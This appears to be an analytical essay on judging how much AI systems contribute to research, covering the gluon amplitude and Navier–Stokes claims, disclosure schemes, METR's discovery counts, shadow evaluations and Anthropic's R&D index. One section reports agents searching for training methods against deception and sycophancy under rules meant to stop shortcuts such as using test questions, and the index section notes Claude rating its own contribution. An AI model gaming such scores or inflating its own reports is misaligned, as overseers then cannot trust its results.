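
### The gluon formula

A result in particle physics from early 2026 has a fuller record. Gluons carry the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate the likely outcomes of gluon collisions. Many had presumed that one kind of gluon amplitude could not exist, but Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara thought it could. Guevara worked out an extremely complicated expression for these amplitudes, but the three could not reduce it to a simple form.

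The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that when Strominger took the problem to OpenAI, the public model ChatGPT-5.2 pro proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal model proved it correct after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and turning them into a paper.

Strominger chose the problem because a concerted effort had failed to solve it, but it was clear enough to pose to a machine. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it selects problems on which people have already done much of the work. The physicists supplied their complicated expression and the belief that a simpler one might exist. They already believed the claim in their paper's title, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*.

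But none of the physicists had the simple formula, so they could not steer the model towards it. They could only tell whether a proposed answer was an improvement, as any researcher does with a real problem. Alex Lupsasca, the former student of Strominger's who invited him to OpenAI, called the result "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". More accurately, AI models found and proved the formula that completed the physicists' discovery. Because Lupsasca works for OpenAI and one of its vice presidents is a co-author, readers have reason to want the full transcripts.

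Lupsasca also has a good example of why the fifth question matters. He had been stuck on an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars, and a ChatGPT model solved it in 11 minutes using a special identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematics journal of the 1950s. The identity was as useful to him as a new idea, but the model had retrieved it. An earlier ChatGPT model "just fumbled" the gluon problem, so the formula was probably not easy to find. That is weak evidence, because a newer model may be better at finding existing results.

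### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven $1 million prize problems, so OpenAI could not have invented the problem to suit its model. In September 2026 the company said that an internal model, running as thousands of agents for about 88 hours, had made significant progress on it. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, OpenAI noted that the result addressed only part of the problem and had not yet been independently verified.

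"Part" needs explaining, because the prize problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them say that a smooth flow stays smooth forever without an outside force. The other two, the forced version, say that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which the solver may design. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) lists OpenAI's result under the forced version.

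Answering the first question therefore also requires finding out who chose that version. If the agents chose it, they made a decision that any mathematician working on the problem has to make. If a person told them to look for a breakdown with an outside force, that person gave them a hint.

The dispute over this result resembles Mestre's. The Irish Times reports that a leading mathematician had been using OpenAI's models to work towards a solution for some time before the company announced its own. Whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on who had the idea, so checking it can't show where its strategy came from.

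A proof allows a sharper comparison than an enzyme because two mathematicians can prove the same theorem by very different routes, whereas two biologists who find the same system have found the same thing. If OpenAI's proof used an odd construction that otherwise appeared only in the mathematician's private sessions, that would be strong evidence of a leak, while a shared textbook technique would be almost no evidence. An outsider would need his dated transcripts, OpenAI's full prompts and logs, and a search of the published literature for the same steps to make the comparison.

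Public accounts of AI results often explain less about methods, assumptions and limits than ordinary papers do. Ding compared AI accounts of 11 mathematical problems with 58 papers by people on the same problems, using programs trained to score how a text presents its research. The human papers scored 1.18 standard deviations higher on explaining their methods and 0.72 higher on stating assumptions and limits. The AI accounts scored 1.01 higher on claiming to have settled the problem. The sample is small, with 11 problems from a handful of organisations, and the scores measure presentation, so they can't show whether any result is correct.

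### Recording what people contributed

Recording human help during the work is much easier than reconstructing it after a dispute has begun. Mathematicians have made most of the proposals for recording it.

First Proof is a challenge that requires the mathematical ideas to come from the AI and not from a person. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) reports that the questions arose in the work of professional mathematicians, who had solved them but had never put the solutions online. The organisers released ten questions in the first round and temporarily withheld the answers. In their own preliminary tests, they ran each question once, with no further interaction. But anyone could try the questions at home, so readers had to trust other entrants' accounts of how much they had helped the AI.

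The second round dealt with this by no longer letting entrants converse with the systems. Four systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three built by academics, received ten new problems under a fixed procedure and had to return their solutions in one go. The organisers then released the solutions, costs, referee reports and logs, so a reader can answer the second and third questions from the record. The problems still came from people who knew the answers, so the wording could contain hints, and asking a model to prove a statement always reveals that the statement is true.

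Acuaviva and Acuaviva's own work is closer to ordinary research, and it carefully documents where its results came from. They report five new results in Banach space theory, a branch of mathematics about infinite-dimensional spaces, and name the mathematician who proposed each problem. They state that no mathematician supplied the next lemma or decided how to use an intermediate observation, but that earlier partial outputs could inform later attempts. They also say that people chose which outputs to promote and corrected minor mistakes, and they put the original AI outputs on a website. Readers can see from this that the model did the proving, while people selected the problems and the outputs.

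Google DeepMind's mathematics papers of 2026 propose two shorter forms of disclosure. One is a level of autonomy for each result, which indicates roughly how people and AI divided the work. The other is an interaction card, which shows the actual messages between them. Levels are quick to read and easy to compare, but two results at the same level may have had quite different help. If a card contains only the important messages, it depends on someone's judgment of which those were, so it should come with the complete log.

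*From Formulation to Articulation* asks for a separate disclosure at each of four stages, since a model may do everything at one stage and nothing at another. The gluon result can serve as an example, with levels inferred from the Gazette's account:

| Stage | Range of levels | Gluon result |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | From F-0, where people supply a specific problem, to F-2, where the AI finds the question after only broad guidance about the field | F-0 |
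| Finding the solution | From S-0, a direct prompt, through S-1, a sustained exchange, to S-2, an automated loop with tools or several agents | S-1, with the 12-hour proof perhaps S-2 |
| Verifying the reasoning | From A-0, where nobody has checked it completely, through A-1, a check by the authors, and A-2, a check by an outside expert, to A-3, a formal check by a proof program | A-1 |
| Explaining the result | From T-0, where the AI writes the final account, to T-2, where people construct it | Probably T-2 |

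A separate scale covers numerical calculations, because even a perfect calculation does not prove the theorem if the argument connecting them is wrong. The paper also treats an idea's origin separately from its verification. If a model supplies a lemma and people verify it, the lemma still came from the model. Likewise, if a proof program verified the Navier–Stokes argument, the model should not get more credit for the strategy.

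The rule for the first stage is the most useful one for judging Anthropic's claim. To qualify for F-2, a project needs substantial evidence of how people first framed the task and what they said afterwards. Without it, nobody can distinguish F-2 from F-1, where a person supplies a broad objective and the AI sharpens it into something that changes the direction of the research. The search for ARTs might qualify for F-2, but Anthropic would have to publish its prompts and examples first.

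All these schemes rely on people to report honestly how they helped, but Maier's two-string experiment shows that honest people can leave out the hint that mattered. Automatic logs are therefore better evidence than recollection. Even a complete log starts with the first prompt, so it omits any earlier conversation that inspired that prompt.

### Counting discoveries instead

In its note, METR examines the pace of discovery without trying to settle who deserves credit for each discovery. If models add much to research, discoveries should be coming faster than before. METR plotted public discoveries over time and looked for a change of slope, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR's staff audited the results but expect that some mistakes remain.

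The clearest change was in software security. People reported 9 vulnerabilities in the data-transfer program cURL in all of 2025, and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up too. In 2026, researchers using AI at least partly solved three problems from five well-known lists of open problems. Such lists are helpful because their compilers chose the problems before anyone knew which ones a model could solve. METR still calls this weak evidence because people so rarely solve problems on these lists.

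METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. One of these is the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where five improvements have been attributed to AI. Someone who judged those five one by one, without looking at the overall pace, might conclude that AI was transforming the field.

A record can also leave out help that a model gave. Reported vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 by early August 2026, but AI received any credit for only 37 of the 342. Models may have helped with many of the others without anyone recording it. Or people may have spent more money and effort on looking, which METR suggests as one explanation for the rise in security discoveries generally.

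A count also treats all human help alike. A proof counts the same whether a mathematician led the model through every step or typed a single sentence and left it to work alone. This may not matter to a government or company that wants to know how fast research is moving, but it matters to someone deciding whether the model can work without the mathematician. METR adds that companies may be keeping some discoveries secret, especially ways of training AI more efficiently, and those would not appear in the count or in any public record of who had the idea.

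## What counts as independent in evaluations of AI research

Whether a model could manage without the mathematician depends on what he did for it, which could range from checking its algebra to choosing the problem. In evaluations of AI research ability, people nearly always choose the problem, so these evaluations measure how well a system carries out research more than whether it can originate it.

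### The steps of a project

A research project has roughly five steps: choosing a question, proposing a method, running it, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. The ecologist chose to ask why the songbird was declining. Suppose she compares twelve nests on lit and unlit streets and finds no difference. She has to judge whether street lighting is the wrong explanation or twelve nests were too few, and then decide whether to count more nests or drop the idea.

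AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, described a similar loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They spent little time on hypotheses and a lot on implementation, but both were crucial. A model could therefore do most of the work in a project, measured in hours, without contributing any of the ideas.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tasks in existing evaluations. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data for a published study and has to reproduce the results. In MLE-Bench, it competes in 75 machine-learning competitions with numerical scores. The table compares these with the speedrunning benchmark and two studies from the summer of 2026.

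| Evaluation | Question | Method | Running it | Interpreting results | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Given | Given | Model | Fixed check | Given |
| MLE-Bench | Given | Model | Model | Fixed score | Model |
| Speedrunning benchmark | Given | Model, with or without a hint | Model | Fixed score | Model |
| Automated alignment researchers | Given | Model | Model | Fixed scores | Model |
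| Shadow evaluations | Given | Model | Model | Model | Model |

Models have improved very quickly on the tasks that require the fewest decisions from them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success on one such benchmark, CORE-Bench, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

A few developers have had a system write whole papers, which can give it more control over the research question, and submitted them to blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would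 have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Unpublished questions, graded by the people who asked them

In what Kirgis and colleagues call a *shadow evaluation*, an AI agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public and does every later step of the research itself. The paper's authors then grade its answer as if they were reviewing for a conference. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other was about designing a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data.

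The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and the general instructions did not mention either topic. The agents could also have their drafts reviewed by another copy of the model and three outside reviewing programs. Since the original papers were unpublished, these reviewers could criticise a draft but could not lead an agent towards the authors' answer.

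People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the software around the model, added 24 hours to the deadline after the agents' own reviews had rated the drafts a "weak reject", and asked for clearer writing. None of this revealed an answer. The questions may have revealed a little, because the people who wrote them had already done the research, and a request for a detector suggests that one is possible.

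The authors rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experiments bizarre and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had concluded no useful signal existed inside the model after trying a few without success. Both reviewers found the writing dense and hard to follow.

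Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and noticed that they resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. This is some evidence that the agents came up with them independently, but it is informal. The reviewers knew their own ideas when they judged the resemblance, and without decoys we can't tell whether most competent newcomers would have started the same way.

The problems arose in the later steps. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. The detector agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it tried no other approach and wrote a paper arguing that such a detector could not work. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded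 by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Yet the agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. When they repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found most of the same faults, but several stronger models have come out since.

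### Automated alignment researchers

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when people also supplied the scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

The researchers chose ten such failures, the smaller models to fix, and three to five tests for each failure. They also set the rules, which allowed each method about 30 minutes of training on one processor and banned copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions. The agents had to come up with the methods. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, with a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of every method's score.

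On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a method raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap to a perfect 1 and gets 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. An agent can't do well by ignoring one of the tests, because a method with results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets 0 overall, although the ordinary average would be 0.33.

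The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the leading methods also beat the untrained models on an extra test that the agents had never seen.

For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then implemented the 30 ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

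The agents had a large advantage because they could try a method, see its score and try again, whereas the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' best method was also chosen by test score from about 150, while there were only about four human ideas per failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The search took several hours to overtake the best human idea, so the agents' early methods were evidently worse than that idea.

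Nobody had a target method in mind, so the scores were not leading in the way the ecologist's questions were. But the scores supplied much of the interpretation of results, the step where the agents in the shadow evaluations made mistakes.

A second experiment compared 30 runs that began from one of the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that current agents may not need direction from experienced researchers. That seems plausible for this kind of task, though the agents in the first group could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try.

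All these agents also had plenty of human guidance from published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on work from 2023. In a single run without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap, compared with 29.4 percent with it. The agents would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Someone would first have to notice the failure and devise a test for it, which is much of what choosing a research question involves in this field.

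### OpenAI's intern and Anthropic's index

AI companies also report how much research their models do in-house. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company might have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The definition therefore leaves the first step to people and allows them to do much of the last two.

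The agents often needed help even within a task. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Supplying a missing password and supplying the decisive idea would both count as interventions. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produced. People may be doing the planning, but the share could also be small because a plan takes few words compared with the code that carries it out.

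Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, and Epoch AI wanted something similar for AI research. It divided the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, listed more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI had automated it. The upper levels are:

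| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the result |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the work measured was at level 5, which requires a system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

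A model can count as one that "leads" a task even when people guide it heavily. If the ecologist asked a model to find out why the songbird was declining, steered it away from cats and warm air, and approved its final explanation, the model could plausibly count as having led the task. The rise since February suggests that people hand over larger pieces of work than before, but it can't show whether they have also stopped supplying the ideas.

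The index also relies on Claude to assess its own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale quite subjective, even though they don't involve a model rating its own contribution.

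METR was cautious about similar figures when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It concluded that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence of the level of risk, partly because of the survey's size and wording. Outsiders may soon be able to check the index. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from other organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees.

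### The help that people get

Marking a model down for needing direction may seem unfair, because human researchers need it too. A doctoral student often gets her problem from an adviser, hears at a group meeting why her first method won't work, and adds the decisive experiment because a reviewer demanded it. The personas paper in the shadow evaluations had seven authors and the detector paper had four, and each team had months to share ideas, while the agents had only automatic reviewers.

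OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. Interns work under supervision, and nobody thinks less of them for not having chosen the question. If we refuse to credit a model with any work that somebody guided, we hold it to a standard that most published researchers would fail.

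This is a good argument against banning all guidance. But it doesn't justify leading questions, because an adviser on a new problem doesn't know the answer either.

The case for the stricter standard is that a success rate that depends on human guidance is the wrong figure for forecasting how fast research could go without people, because guidance is the scarce input that AI would have to replace. If guidance takes up 5 percent of a project's time and AI does the rest instantly, the project goes 20 times as fast, and more computing power can't speed it up further. In general, if people still have to do a share g of the work one step after another, the maximum speed-up is 1/g.

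Human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The psychologist Gary Marcus called *When AI builds itself* a "bait and switch", arguing that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself, Tom's Hardware reports.

But a twentyfold speed-up would still be enormous, so forecasters can't ignore guided work either. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* explicitly counts guided work. One of its levels is AI that triples the pace of research labour, partly by working closely with people and partly by doing longer tasks and asking for help. Its rough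 estimate is that this would make AI progress as a whole about 1.6 times as fast.

The two standards are therefore useful for different forecasts. A forecast for the next year or two depends heavily on how well models work with guidance and how much guidance they need, while a forecast of research that no longer needs people depends on how well models work without guidance.

### Reporting both figures

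An evaluator can measure both. For example, she could collect 100 questions from unpublished ecology papers and give each to an AI system twice. In one run, the system gets only the question and a fixed set of neutral follow-ups. In the other, it also gets three hours of unrestricted advice from an experienced ecologist who hasn't heard the paper's answer. Doctoral students work on the same questions under the same two conditions, with a different student for each attempt. Reviewers who don't know who or what wrote each resulting paper spend two hours deciding whether it is good enough to publish.

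| | Without advice | With three hours of advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 4 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Doctoral students | 10 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

The result of 30 out of 100 supports the claim that, with a few hours of expert advice, the system can turn nearly a third of such questions into publishable research. A laboratory deciding whether to use the system needs this figure. The result also supports the comparison with a supervised student, since the difference of five in 100 between them could easily be chance.

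Working alone from a good question, the system succeeded in 4 of 100 attempts. This is the result to use when forecasting research without people, though with only 100 attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 percent. People also do badly at this task without advice: students succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts.

The evaluator should also report the experts' time. With advice, each attempt takes five hours, three for the adviser and two for the reviewer, so 100 attempts take 500 hours, or about 17 per publishable paper. Without advice, 100 attempts take 200 hours of reviewing and produce four publishable papers, or 50 hours per paper. Leaving the system alone would therefore use more expert time per publishable paper, as long as people have to pick out the good ones.

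A reliable automatic reviewer would reverse this, because people would no longer have to spend time on failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether such a reviewer exists yet. The agents never recommended acceptance in their own reviews, but both papers were bad, so the agents may have recognised poor work or may reject every paper.

Neither figure shows whether the system could have found the questions itself, because the ecologists had already found them. To test that, the evaluator could name only the field and ask the system for questions worth a year's work. She could then mix its questions with some from working ecologists and ask other ecologists which they would take on, without telling them where each question came from.
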